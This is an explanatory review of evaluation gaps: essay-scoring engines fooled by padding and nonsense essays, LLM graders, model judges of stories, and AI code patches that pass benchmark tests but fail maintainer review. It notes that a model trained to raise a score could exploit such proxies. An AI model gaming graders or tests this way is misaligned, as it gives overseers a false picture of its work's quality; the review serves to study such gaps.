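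According to the summary in Wendler and Bridgeman, the writers expected 30 of the essays to score too high, and 26 did. For eight of the 26, the automated score was at least two points above the human readers' average. Two of the most effective tricks were repeating the same paragraphs several times and repeating one paragraph with a new first sentence, a few different key words and the other sentences reordered. Rambling and faulty logic also worked when the essay had relevant words and complex sentences.

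In *Machine Scoring Fails the Test*, the National Council of Teachers of English, which opposes machine scoring, describes some of the largest gaps between machine and human scores. E-rater gave a 6 to some essays that merely agreed with the statement in the question when the task was to analyze it. Human readers scored those essays very low.

Getting e-rater to score an essay too low was harder, and only 10 of 24 attempts worked. This suggests that some of the undeserved high scores had little to do with the tricks. E-rater at that time seldom gave very high or very low scores. That tendency would have led it to overrate many bad essays whose authors weren't trying to fool it, but it can't explain a score of 6.

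The tricks made e-rater's scores a poor guide to human scores but hardly affected agreement between people. On ordinary GRE essays of the period, e-rater came within one point of human raters 93 percent of the time, and two people came within one point of each other 99 percent of the time. On the essays in this experiment, those figures fell to 65 and 92 percent. The two readers' scores still had a correlation of 0.82 with each other, but e-rater's correlations with them were only 0.42 and 0.37.

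### Essays made by a program

In 2014 Les Perelman, who had directed writing programs at MIT, and three undergraduates wrote software to produce nonsense essays. Their Basic Automatic BS Essay Language (BABEL) Generator, which they built over four weekly meetings, takes one to three keywords and produces paragraphs of long, rare words in plausible sentence patterns. In *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater*, Perelman (2020) quotes from an essay that e-rater gave a 6: "Gravity catalyzes brains to transmit pendulums to remuneration."

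Perelman submitted 38 BABEL essays to a GRE practice website that used e-rater. To make longer ones, he generated two essays from the same keywords and randomly interleaved their paragraphs. Every essay scored at least 4, and 16 scored 6. BABEL essays also received high scores from the three other graders the group could access.

Fourteen of the 16 top-scoring essays had between 950 and 999 words, which Perelman takes as evidence that e-rater rewards length. That is plausible, since a longer essay has room for more and longer parts. But his article doesn't give the lengths of the other 22 essays, which may have been just as long. The experiment also had no human readers for comparison, though a human reader would be very unlikely to give these essays a 4.

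### Human raters and a nonsense detector

The testing industry mainly replies that e-rater isn't the only grader on important exams. ETS acknowledges that human raters can judge the quality of an argument and the truth of its claims, and it has paired e-rater with a human rater on the GRE since 2008. Under the rules that Perelman quotes, the final score is the average of the two scores if they closely agree. If they don't, a second person reads the essay, and the two human scores are averaged instead.

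Having a person score each essay alongside e-rater works well against BABEL essays. A person might give such an essay a 1 and e-rater a 5, so a second person would read it and e-rater's score would not count. The check works less well against moderate padding. Suppose a person gives an essay the 3 it deserves, but padding raises e-rater's score to 4. If the rules treat a one-point gap as close agreement and average the two scores, the student gains half a point.

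ETS has also added filters that flag suspicious essays, such as repetitive or off-topic ones. *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays* (Cahill, Chodorow and Flor, 2018) describes a filter built for BABEL. The researchers generated 106,239 BABEL essays for 100 exam questions. The 2014 version of e-rater gave most of them a 4 or 5, and none of its existing filters flagged any of the essays. The 2016 version gave many of them lower scores, but its scores didn't change on a task in which examinees compare two sources. According to Perelman, nearly all the nonsense essays on that task still received a 5.

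The detector uses the same features as e-rater but combines them differently, by taking a vote among many decision trees. In a test on 41,260 essays, it separated BABEL essays from student essays without error. The researchers then ran it on 434,656 other student essays. Their table shows that it flagged 90 (their abstract gives 76, the number for one of the five exam tasks). Human raters had scored 89 of the 90 at 1 or marked them unscorable, so the detector did almost no harm to genuine work.

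The detector may not identify nonsense as such. Cahill and colleagues measured how far each feature's values differed between BABEL essays and student essays, on a scale from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for no overlap. Vocabulary sophistication scored 1.00 on all five tasks. The feature designed to measure coherence scored between 0.22 and 0.59 on four of them and 0.88 on the fifth. The rare words in BABEL essays were enough to distinguish them from student essays, whether or not the sentences made sense. The researchers observe that "Why is holiday so boisterous to gluttony?" makes no more sense when "rowdy" and "greed" replace "boisterous" and "gluttony".

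They also tried a more general measure, the average relatedness in meaning between all pairs of content words in an essay. On a task that asks for an opinion, BABEL essays averaged 0.093 and student essays 0.132, and the two groups' values overlapped very little. On a task that asks for a comparison of two sources, the averages were 0.093 and 0.103, with much more overlap. This measure would penalize essays that jump between unrelated subjects, but a shuffled essay would get the same value as the original.

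The filter therefore stops one kind of nonsense, but e-rater still uses the same formula to score any essay the filter doesn't flag. ETS can reasonably reply that no student will produce a BABEL essay in an exam room and that milder tricks achieve little. In an earlier ETS experiment that Cahill and colleagues describe, replacing up to 5 percent of an essay's words with longer, rarer synonyms left between 80 and 90 percent of e-rater's scores unchanged. Perelman objects that 5 percent is only ten words in a 200-word essay.

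Scores from real exams suggest that the problem also occurs outside experiments. Perelman recounts that ETS researchers found e-rater scored GRE issue essays from mainland China more than half a point higher than human raters did. They suggested that coaching schools might be teaching students to memorize long passages, which a person would recognize as somewhat off-topic but e-rater would reward for their grammar and structure. Memorization is only one possible explanation, since later research in Wendler and Bridgeman's collection found that e-rater was also too lenient on language errors and tended to overvalue long essays.

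The high correlations between e-rater and human raters come mostly from students who were trying to write a good essay. For them, length and vocabulary are by-products of ability, so these features rise with the quality of the argument. Someone writing for the score can increase both features without improving the argument. Correlations from ordinary essays can't show how e-rater will score that kind of writing, because few essays in the sample combine strong features with a worthless argument. The same concern applies to a model trained to increase a score, even if nobody intends it to cheat.

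### Language models as essay graders

A language model can process what an essay says as well as its measurable features, so a grader built on one could penalize nonsense without a special detector. In *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, Walsh and Ivan (2026) tested such a grader, which they had built with GPT-5 models. It scores short answers about how to handle situations at work or in a study group. The language model identifies relevant behavior, such as suggesting ways to resolve a conflict, and a regression converts the results into a score from 1 to 5. The researchers added text to the end of each of 545 answers from 318 students.

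| Text added to the answer | Average length in words | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54 | 3.11 |
| A second copy of the answer | 107 | 2.82 |
| A sentence naming the skill under test | 62 | 3.09 |
| A restatement of the situation | 96 | 3.12 |
| A stock sentence about being respectful | 66 | 3.28 |

Repetition, which had fooled e-rater in 2001, lowered the score in Walsh and Ivan's study. In an earlier study they cite, doubling an answer in the same way had raised scores by 0.93 points on a six-point scale, but that grader was built on an older type of language model. Restating the situation made the answers 77 percent longer and had no real effect on the score. Only the stock sentence, a promise to be respectful and non-judgmental, raised it. Part of that gain may be fair, since the promise does add something to an answer about a conflict, but a student could memorize the sentence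 and use it for every question.

Walsh and Ivan also paired answers with the wrong questions and report that their grader penalized the mismatched pairs heavily. Other graders have been more lenient. *Overview of the Sensemaking Task at the ELOQUENT 2025 Lab* (2025) describes a competition in which language models rated answers to questions about a set text. The organizers replaced or scrambled the questions and left the answers alone, so the ratings should have fallen sharply. GPT-4.1-nano's average rating fell from 65.5 to 26.4, Gemma-3-27b's from 82.9 to 59.4, and Mistral-7b's only from 62.5 to 57.7. All three are small models, and stronger ones may do better. *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026) reports that a model sorting short answers into five categories was also lenient, labeling a significant portion of the irrelevant answers "Partially Correct".

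There is less evidence about essays with their paragraphs in the wrong order. The answers in Walsh and Ivan's study were too short to test this. The ELOQUENT organizers scrambled the words of some answers or substituted unrelated material, and Gemma's average rating fell to 32.9. But scrambling words destroys the grammar along with the argument, so the result doesn't show whether a grader would give low scores to well-written paragraphs in a nonsensical order.

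Testing graders on fluent essays with weak arguments is also difficult, because someone has to establish how good the arguments are. In *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026), GPT-4.1 wrote 20 essays for the Estonian school-leaving exam, given the exam task, two source texts and the official rubric rewritten as advice. Nineteen of the essays received the maximum of 27 points, and the other lost one point for spelling. Among 764 student essays, one human grader gave the maximum seven times and another gave it twice, and the average was 13.95. The total scores don't show whether the model argued better than nearly all the students or only followed the rubric more closely. Because so few students came near the maximum, a grader's agreement with people on student essays is weak evidence of how well it can judge essays like the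 model's.

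## Stories judged by critics, lay readers and language models

Graders can at least check whether an exam essay answers its question, but a story usually has a looser purpose, and readers want different things from it. In some studies comparing AI and human fiction, people preferred the AI's stories, while in others they almost always preferred the human ones. In *The Reader is the Metric*, Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025) reanalyzed five public datasets to test whether differences between readers explain these conflicting results.

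### Five datasets and their readers

The five datasets contain 1,471 stories and ratings from 101 readers, 68 of whom were business students. Crowd workers rated the stories in the largest dataset, which has 1,056 stories by people and ten older story generators. In the other four, how often readers preferred the AI text varied widely.

| Texts | Human writers | Readers | AI text preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
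| Film synopses of about 80 words | Contributors to public film databases | Business students | 57.6% |
| Comic accounts of a fight with a pterodactyl | Writing students | Writing students | 23.0% |
| Film synopses of about 600 words | The writer Patricio Pron | Critics and scholars | 13.1% |
| Short stories of 1,000 to 2,400 words | Authors in *The New Yorker* | Writers, teachers and literary agents | 2.2% |

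Marco and colleagues described each story with 17 features that software can compute without a human-written example, including average sentence length, range of vocabulary, ease of reading, changes in sentiment and the similarity of neighboring sentences. To estimate what mattered to each reader, they added up that reader's ratings of each story, paired stories with different totals, and subtracted one story's features from the other's. For each reader, they then trained a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, to predict from those differences which story the reader had preferred.

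The researchers next measured how much each forest relied on each feature, which gave every reader a profile of 17 weights. A clustering program sorted the profiles into two groups without any information about who the readers were. Most of the business students and crowd workers fell into one group and most of the critics into the other, while the writing students were split.

In the first group, which Marco and colleagues call surface-focused readers, sentence length, grammatical complexity, range of vocabulary and ease of reading had more weight. In the second group, which they call holistic readers, the mix of topics, changes in sentiment, variation in sentence length and variety of rhetorical devices had more weight.

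The second label overstates what the features measure. Variation in sentence length is as much a surface property as average sentence length, and rhetorical variety is the number of kinds of rhetorical device the software detects. None of the 17 features measures whether an ending follows from what came before. Critics may well judge that, but a forest model can only pick up computed features that happen to accompany it. The weights also have no sign, so a large weight on readability doesn't show whether the reader liked easy or difficult prose. The researchers inferred the direction from the average features of the texts that each group tended to favor.

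A more basic problem is that the business students and the critics read different stories. An 80-word synopsis has little room for a change of mood, so changes in sentiment may not predict anyone's preferences among synopses, even a critic's. The two groups of profiles could therefore partly reflect two kinds of text. The writing students are the best evidence against this explanation, because they all read stories written to the same prompt and still split between the groups. But each rated only 13 stories, which is very little data for estimating 17 weights, so some of the split may be noise. A cleaner test would have critics and lay readers judge the same stories.

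The studies also used different writers. The business students compared stories by a small language model with anonymous database entries, while the literary experts compared stories by commercial chatbots with stories from *The New Yorker*. Either group might have given a different verdict on the other's material. Differences between readers probably explain part of the conflict between the studies, but we can't tell how much from these data.

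### Fourteen questions for literary experts

The *New Yorker* comparison comes from *Art or Artifice?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues, 2023), which set out to measure creativity in finished stories. Eight writers and teachers of writing proposed criteria, which the researchers condensed into 14 yes-or-no questions on matters such as pacing, character, clichés, subtext and whether the ending feels earned. One question is whether the story's elements form a "unified, engaging, and satisfying whole".

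The researchers chose 12 stories from the magazine and summarized each plot in a sentence. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 each wrote a story from every summary. The drafts tended to be too short, so the researchers had the models expand them, up to 20 times, until each was within 200 words of the original's length. Ten new experts then judged the 48 stories without knowing their sources. Three experts judged each story.

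The magazine's stories passed 84.7 percent of the tests on average. Claude's passed 30.0 percent, GPT-4's 27.9 percent and GPT-3.5's 8.7 percent. The experts also ranked each set of four stories that shared a plot, and they put the magazine's story first 89 percent of the time.

The magazine set a very high standard, since its authors included Haruki Murakami and Annie Ernaux, and the experiment had no stories by amateurs. The repeated expansions may also have damaged the pacing and unity of the models' stories. The experts correctly guessed that more than 80 percent of the GPT stories came from an AI, and this suspicion could have lowered the marks they gave. Suspicion probably wasn't the main cause of the low marks, because the experts more often took Claude's stories for the work of an amateur, and those stories passed barely more tests than GPT-4's.

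Chakrabarty and colleagues also gave the 14 questions to three language models, explained each question in detail, and told the models to give reasons before answering. The models' verdicts barely correlated with the experts', so a developer who relied on those models as judges in 2023 would have learned almost nothing about how literary experts would receive a story.

### Coherence as average similarity

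Two of the 17 features in Marco and colleagues' analysis have names that suggest they measure whether a story holds together. Local coherence is the average similarity of neighboring sentences:

C_local = (1/(S − 1)) Σ cos(e_i, e_{i+1})

S is the number of sentences, and e_i is a vector that represents the meaning of sentence i. The cosine of two vectors is 1 when they point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. For global coherence, the software divides the story into M sections of equal length and compares every section with every other:

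C_global = (2/(M(M − 1))) Σ_{i<j} cos(t_i, t_j)

Here t_i is the mixture of topics in section i. A statistical model finds the topics by grouping words that tend to occur together, such as "barn", "plough" and "harvest".

Suppose a story has three sections and two topics, the farm and the sea. A woman leaves her family's farm, works on a ship, and comes home to tell her father about the voyage and sell the land. The sections' mixtures of farm and sea might be (0.9, 0.1), (0.1, 0.9) and (0.5, 0.5). The first two sections have a similarity of 0.22, and each has a similarity of 0.78 with the third, so C_global is 0.59.

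If her homecoming comes first and her departure last, the plot no longer makes sense, but C_global is still 0.59, because the formula averages all pairs of sections and ignores their order. Three sections of farm chores in which nothing happens score 1.00. If the father dies in the first section and buys her a drink in the third, the topics hardly change and neither does the score. A plot needs events that change the situation and depend on earlier events, and average similarity between sections measures neither.

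C_local depends on the order of sentences, but it rises when each sentence resembles the one before. It therefore tends to be higher for a writer who keeps repeating the point than for one who cuts from a conversation to a memory.

Marco and colleagues computed both features for the same stories, so the experts' answers to the question about a unified whole allow a rough comparison.

| Source of the stories | Local coherence | Global coherence | Experts' "yes" on a unified whole |
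|---|---|---|---|
| *The New Yorker* | 0.306 | 0.203 | 91.7% |
| Claude 1.3 | 0.353 | 0.188 | 55.6% |
| GPT-4 | 0.356 | 0.188 | 33.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.414 | 0.179 | 22.2% |

Ranking the four sources by local coherence reverses the experts' order. Ranking them by global coherence puts the magazine first, but the values are so close together that the order means little. It also doesn't carry over to the 600-word synopses, where GPT-4 scored higher than Pron on both global coherence (0.359 to 0.326) and local coherence (0.476 to 0.324), although the critics strongly preferred Pron. Marco and colleagues present these features as descriptions of a text, not as marks for quality. They are reasonable descriptions, but it would be a mistake to take the name "global coherence" literally and use the score to decide whether a plot works.

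### Planted contradictions

Since 2023, models have begun writing far longer stories, and researchers have asked model judges to decide whether a story contradicts itself, which is a narrower task than judging whether it is satisfying. The answer is also easier to check, because anyone can compare the passages said to conflict.

Ahuja, Sclar and Tsvetkov (2025), in *Finding Flawed Fictions*, built a test from human-written short stories, mostly old fairy tales, myths and legends. They define a continuity error as a statement that the rest of the story shows to be false. If F is the set of statements that hold in the story and φ is the suspect one, then φ is an error when

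F without φ ⇒ not φ

The definition also lets the reader draw on ordinary knowledge of the world, since stories leave a great deal unsaid.

To plant an error, a language model divided a story into three acts, picked a fact from the first that mattered moderately to the later ones, and rewrote the story as though that fact were false. The researchers then joined the original first act to the rewritten second and third. For example, if the first act established that a miller was blind, the later acts would show him reading letters. At least three people checked each planted error, and about 70 percent of the edited stories passed. The final set has 207 flawed stories and 207 intact ones, with an average length of 731 words. A second set of 200 fairy tales averages 2,703 words.

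The table gives two scores out of 100. The first is how often a judge correctly said whether a story had an error. The second also requires the judge to point to the conflicting sentences if the story has an error.

| Judge | Short stories: detected | Short stories: located | Longer stories: detected | Longer stories: located |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answering "no error" | 50 | 50 | 51 | 51 |
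| GPT-4o with step-by-step reasoning | 64 | 58 | 56 | 42 |
| o1 | 70 | 65 | 61 | 53 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 76 | 67 | 56 | 35 |
| English students | 76 | 68 | – | – |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched the English students on the short stories but did worse at locating errors in the longer ones than a baseline that always answers "no error". The best model on the longer stories, o1, scored only two points above that baseline. The students judged a sample of 50 short stories, so their scores are approximate, and nobody measured human performance on the longer set.

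Ahuja and colleagues also tried a program that checked every pair of sentences in a story for contradictions. It scored 53 on detecting errors in the short stories and only 4 on locating them. Two sentences that conflict in isolation often fit together in context, for instance when a character is lying. The language models also mistook a villain's pretended kindness for an inconsistency, miscounted the surviving characters and objected to magic in fairy tales. The students rarely made such reasoning errors, but they overlooked details.

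The researchers then used their best detector on AI fiction. It flagged errors in 14 percent of the original tales and in 27 to 53 percent of modern retellings, depending on the model that wrote them. Some of the increase is real, but the detector was wrong about a quarter of the time on the test set, and it may make more mistakes on retellings than on the originals. One kind of error the researchers describe is a horse that talks to its owner in a modern setting without surprising anyone, though a reader who likes magical realism might see nothing wrong with that.

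### Contradictions in longer stories

*Finding Flawed Fictions* tested models that are now well out of date on stories of at most 4,000 words. *Lost in Stories* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) asked models for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words and sorted contradictions into 19 types, from changed eye color to abandoned plotlines. Its automated checker used o4-mini, which had to quote both conflicting passages. On 200 stories with 1,000 planted errors, the checker found 55 percent of the planted errors, and 88 percent of the errors it reported were planted.

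Two professional web novelists found an average of only about 14 percent each, according to the results table (the text gives 17 percent). That is a poor estimate of what a careful reader can find, because the novelists earned one dollar per story and finished all 200 within two days, so they can't have spent long on any of them.

The checker then counted contradictions in stories that models had written for 2,000 prompts. GPT-5's stories had 0.11 per 10,000 words, Claude Sonnet 4.5's had 0.52, GPT-4o's had 0.71, and the weakest models' had more than 3. When a story contradicted itself about geography, the two conflicting passages were on average 31 percent of the story apart, or about 2,800 words in a story of 9,000. An evaluator who sees only the preceding few paragraphs would miss a contradiction across that distance. For switches of perspective, such as from "I" to "she", the distance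 was about 5 percent.

These rates depend heavily on the judge. In *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking*, Wan and Chen (2026) used 100 of the same prompts with different instructions and a newer judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Counting the same way, they found 5.4 contradictions per 10,000 words in stories that GPT-5.6 Luna wrote in a single request. That is about 50 times the rate Li and colleagues reported for GPT-5. A newer model is very unlikely to be that much less consistent, so most of the gap must come from how the judges searched. Rates from different judges can't be compared, and a low rate doesn't show that a story is free of contradictions.

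A story's length affects the judge as well as the writer. When Wan and Chen gave the judge complete stories, it listed an average of 3.7 contradictions in stories of 20,000 words, 6.8 at 50,000 words and 9.3 at 100,000. The rate per 10,000 words fell from 1.78 to 0.91. The researchers attribute this fall to the judge, which couldn't list every contradiction in so much text, rather than to models becoming more consistent as their novels get longer.

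They solved this by marking roughly the last 10,000 words of each story. The judge received the whole story but reported only contradictions that surfaced in the marked part. It therefore had a similar amount of text to search whatever the story's length, and could still check each statement against everything before it.

To test the method, Wan and Chen inserted 120 pairs of contradictory statements into stories, with up to 101,000 words between the two statements. The judge found 119 of them under the intended category, and distance made no difference. In 2025, a weaker judge had found 93 percent in stories of 10,000 to 20,000 words but only 53 percent in stories of 50,000 to 100,000. The planted contradictions were explicit and conspicuous, so the experiment provides little evidence about subtle ones. The judge also reported a contradiction of the expected type in a quarter of the control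 pairs, which were consistent.

Other systems search the book for relevant passages before they judge an extract. Stubler (2025) tested this on 120 full-length books in *Assessing Story Coherence of Long Narratives using Large Language Models*. The systems that retrieved context from the rest of the book could distinguish coherent samples from incoherent ones, but a baseline check couldn't.

Wan and Chen also had the judge rate the quality of each story from 1 to 10 on five criteria written for its prompt. In one test, a writing system rewrote a running summary after each chapter and used it to write the next. As the target length grew from 10,000 to 100,000 words, contradictions in its stories rose from 9.2 to 11.8 per 10,000 words, while its quality score stayed at about 9.0. The score may have measured what it was meant to, since the criteria covered qualities such as how gradually a stranger's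 true nature emerges. But a developer who watched only that score would have missed the increase in contradictions.

A second system kept a structured record of each character's situation, past events and unresolved plot promises. At 100,000 words, its stories had 7.2 contradictions per 10,000 words and a slightly higher quality score of 9.2. The record helped most with exact facts and less with finishing plotlines. Contradictions in what characters remembered fell by half, from 2.09 to 1.05, while abandoned plotlines fell only from 1.18 to 0.85. With GPT-5.6 Luna as the writer, abandoned plotlines hardly changed (1.94 to 1.90), even though the record listed the unresolved promises.

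Model judges have become much better at finding explicit contradictions, but this doesn't show that their other judgments about stories now match those of literary experts. Wan and Chen's quality scores come from a model, and no critics read the 100,000-word stories.

### Whose taste counts

The business students who preferred AI synopses weren't making a mistake. A synopsis written for ordinary filmgoers succeeds if it interests them, whatever a critic thinks. The experts in *Art or Artifice?* applied the standards of a particular literary culture, which values subtext and original form. A reader who wants a reliable thriller on a long flight may care about neither. Marco and colleagues therefore treat disagreement between readers as information instead of averaging it away. An average over their 101 readers would mostly reflect the taste of the 68 business students, and a developer who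 trained a model on it would be choosing that audience without saying so.

Whether a story contradicts itself is less a matter of taste. If a character dies in chapter two and attends a wedding in chapter nine without explanation, that is a contradiction even if readers enjoyed the book and never noticed. Both lay readers and critics can be wrong about this. The English students missed planted errors because they overlooked details, and the novelists missed most of theirs.

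Two conflicting statements in a story are not necessarily a mistake by the author. The narrator may be lying, or a character's death may have been faked to set up a later twist. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their checker doesn't distinguish deliberate contradictions from errors. To tell them apart, a judge needs the rest of the story and sometimes some idea of what the author was trying to do.

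A real mistake may also not matter much. Arthur Conan Doyle gave Dr. Watson's war wound two different locations, an example that Ahuja and colleagues take from the philosopher David Lewis. This plain contradiction has done the Sherlock Holmes stories little harm, but it would ruin a mystery whose solution depended on which limb was injured. As with errors in summaries, the seriousness of a contradiction depends on what the work is for.

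Informed readers have more room to disagree about theme and purpose, though the experts' agreement scores only partly fit that pattern. Chakrabarty and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters. It was 0.66 both on whether a story had more than one level of meaning and on whether it offered an original idea, but only 0.27 on whether its elements formed a unified whole.

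The choice of stories partly explains this. Raters found several levels of meaning in nearly 89 percent of verdicts on the magazine's stories, compared with 3 to 11 percent of verdicts on the models' stories. Raters can agree well on such a lopsided set and still disagree about which of two good stories has the richer theme. The wording of the coherence question also matters. Experts had to judge whether the whole was unified, engaging and satisfying, so two who found the same loose ends could answer differently because one enjoyed the story anyway.

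An evaluation can list a story's contradictions separately, quoting both passages so that any reader can check them, and leave the author or editor to decide which ones to fix. For theme, originality and enjoyment, it can report what each kind of reader preferred and who those readers were. The experts in the 2023 study agreed much more closely on how many tests a story passed (a correlation of 0.69) than on most of the individual tests, but an editor can't tell from the total which tests a story failed.

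## Code patches that pass the tests and fail the maintainer's review

Evaluations of software rely mostly on executable tests because a program, unlike a story, can be run to see whether it works. But maintainers want more from a change than the right output on a few inputs. Researchers have asked some maintainers to review changes that AI systems wrote, including many that had passed the tests.

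### From an issue to a merged patch

An open-source project keeps its code in a repository, a shared collection of files with a record of every change. Someone who finds a bug or wants a new feature describes it in an issue. To resolve the issue, a developer writes a patch, a set of lines to add, remove or alter, and submits it in a pull request, a request to merge it into the project's main code. Projects also keep unit tests, short pieces of code that run one part of the program and compare the result with the expected one. A test for a function that rounds prices might check that 2.499 becomes 2.50.

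A maintainer, one of the people in charge of the project, then reviews the patch. The maintainer checks whether it solves the problem without disturbing anything else, and whether the next person to work on the code will understand it. If the patch fails any of these checks, the maintainer requests changes and the developer tries again.

The benchmark SWE-bench Verified keeps the issue and the tests but leaves out the review. As OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains, each of its 500 tasks comes from a resolved issue in one of 12 projects written in the language Python. An AI agent, meaning a model that can open files, edit them and run commands, receives the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the fix. Evaluators apply the agent's patch and run two sets of tests that the agent hasn't seen:

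- FAIL_TO_PASS tests fail on the original code and pass with the human developer's fix. They check whether the patch resolves the issue.
- PASS_TO_PASS tests pass both before and after the human fix. They check whether the patch has broken something that used to work.

A patch succeeds only if it passes every test in both sets. In one task, a function in the algebra library SymPy crashes on the expression (2*x)/(x-1), and the new test runs the function on that same expression. A patch that fixed this case but left the function crashing on similar ones could succeed, unless another test covered them.

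### Eighteen issues and no mergeable patches

METR, a nonprofit that studies how well AI systems work on their own, compared tests with human review on a small scale in its *Research Update* of August 2025. Its researchers gave 18 issues from two large open-source projects to an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Human developers had taken 1.3 hours on average to resolve each issue. The agent passed all of the original developers' tests 38 percent of the time, with a margin of error of 19 points. The researchers then read 15 of its patches and judged that the projects could not merge any of them without substantial extra work.

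Four of the 15 patches passed the tests, but one still got the core functionality wrong. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three broke formatting or typing rules, and two had other code quality problems. The researchers estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make one of the four ready to merge, about a third of the time the original developers spent on the whole job.

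Four patches are far too few for a reliable percentage. And the reviewers were METR's own staff, who could only guess what the maintainers would have accepted.

### Maintainers who didn't know who wrote the patch

For a larger study in March 2026, METR recruited four active maintainers. Two work on the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one on Sphinx, which builds documentation, and one on the testing tool pytest. These three projects supply 95 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified.

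The maintainers reviewed 296 patches by five AI models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Of these, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, all of which the projects had merged. METR didn't tell them where any patch came from.

The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub, where their projects normally handle pull requests, and either accepted each patch or requested changes. METR departed from their normal routine in two ways. The projects' automatic checks couldn't run on such old versions of the code, so METR told the maintainers that the patches had passed a set of tests. Because nobody had instructed the agents to write tests, METR also asked the maintainers to overlook missing ones, which favored the AI patches.

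The maintainers accepted only 32 of the 47 human patches (68 percent). Most of the rejected patches were close to acceptable, since the maintainers rated about 85 percent of all the human patches as at least 80 percent of the way to a merge. METR concludes that the final decision is partly subjective. A project's standards can also change between the original merge and a second review.

METR therefore treats 68 percent as full marks. If maintainers accept a model's patches on 34 percent of the tasks, its adjusted score is

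34% / 68% = 50%

The test scores don't need this adjustment because all the human patches pass the tests. The division is exact only if maintainers reject good patches at the same rate regardless of who wrote them, and never accept a bad one.

On average, the models' test scores were 34.9 points above their acceptance rates before the adjustment and 24.2 points above them after it. The underlying averages follow from these two gaps. If a is the average test score and m the average acceptance rate,

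a − m = 34.9

a − m/0.68 = 24.2

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives 0.47m = 10.7, so m is about 23 percent and a about 58 percent.

| | Resolved according to the tests | Resolved according to maintainers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before adjustment | about 58% | about 23% | 34.9 points |
| After adjustment | about 58% | about 33% | 24.2 points |

METR says maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests, even after the adjustment, but these averages imply about 42 percent.

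The adjustment depends on only 47 patches, so the true acceptance rate for human patches could plausibly be anywhere from 55 to 81 percent. That range would put the adjusted gap between about 16 and 30 points. Maintainers may also have recognized some of the human patches. A maintainer who remembered merging a patch would probably accept it again, which would raise the 68 percent acceptance rate and make the AI patches look worse by comparison. Neither problem seems large enough to remove the gap, which also appeared in each of the three projects separately.

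There is much less evidence that the gap is growing, and METR itself calls that evidence weak. METR fitted trend lines to the five models by release date and found that adjusted acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores did. The standard error was 5.5 points, so the difference isn't significant at the usual 5 percent level. The difference shrinks to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when the analysis includes only the models that were the best available at their release. In scikit-learn the gap appeared to narrow. Without the adjustment, the difference in trend is 15.5 points a year, partly because a model that improved from useless to as good as the human developers would gain 100 points on the tests and only 68 from the maintainers.

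### Missed intent and faulty style

The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. Some patches didn't resolve the issue or had bugs. Others broke code elsewhere in the project, and others had poor code quality, such as wordy code or code that ignored the project's conventions.

Some of these patches fail to do what the person who wrote the issue wanted. Others may do exactly what the issue describes but break other parts of the program. These also miss the intent, because people who report a bug expect the rest of the program to keep working, though they rarely say so because they assume any developer knows it. Both kinds of patch passed tests meant to catch them, since the benchmark checks the fix and the surrounding code only where someone had already written a test.

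A reviewer can often see that a function is long-winded or badly named without reading the issue or the rest of the project. A patch with these style faults may still do everything its user needs. Rejecting it for style shows that the tests and the maintainer apply different standards, but it doesn't show that the model misunderstood the job.

The 24-point gap includes rejections for all these reasons, so it overstates how often the models missed the purpose of a task. Many rejected patches were nearly ready. When METR counted a patch as successful if the maintainer considered it more than 80 percent of the way to a merge, the unadjusted gap fell from 34.9 to 23.8 points.

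The mix of reasons for rejection also varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers found more core failures among its passing patches. The improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was mainly in code quality, where GPT-5 was substantially weaker than Anthropic's models. A developer who looked only at test scores couldn't tell these kinds of progress apart.

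METR doesn't claim that the models can't write acceptable patches. Each agent had one attempt and received no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review. METR thinks that better instructions would probably fix many of the problems with quality and conventions. The study also used only one agent setup, and its newest model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from 2025, so the figures may not hold for current models.

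### Valid patches that fail the tests

Tests can also reject correct patches. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports on 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in the tests or the description for 82 of the tasks (59.4 percent).

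The most common flaw, in 35.5 percent of the audited tasks, was a test that required one particular way of writing the solution. One task is to change a tool that draws diagrams of Python code so that it shows the type of each value. The human developer happened to name a helper function `get_annotation`, and the tests import it by that name. The issue describing the task doesn't mention the name, so a patch that solves the problem with a differently named function fails before the tests start.

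In another 18.8 percent, the tests checked for behavior that the description left out. For example, a SymPy developer fixed three problems with one function in a single pull request. The benchmark's description covers only one of them, but its tests cover all three. Models often fixed the described problem and failed the tests for the other two.

The 59.4 percent applies only to the tasks OpenAI audited, which it chose because a strong model kept failing them. The 82 flawed tasks make up 16 percent of all 500, and the true share could be higher because nobody audited the other 362. Auditing failed tasks was also more likely to reveal overly strict tests than overly lenient ones, which turn up among the tasks that models pass. METR reviewed mainly passing patches, so each study concentrated on errors that the other was likely to miss.

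Strict tests matter for METR's result too, because METR counted every patch that failed the tests as one a maintainer would reject. To check this assumption, maintainers reviewed 31 failing patches for 27 issues. The tests had wrongly failed a valid patch on only one issue, and correcting for that rate barely changed the results. But 27 issues is a small sample, and OpenAI's audit suggests the true rate could be higher. If a quarter of the failing patches were acceptable, the adjusted gap would fall from 24 points to about 14. Maintainers would still have accepted a smaller share of the AI patches that passed the tests than of the human patches, because that comparison doesn't include the failing patches.

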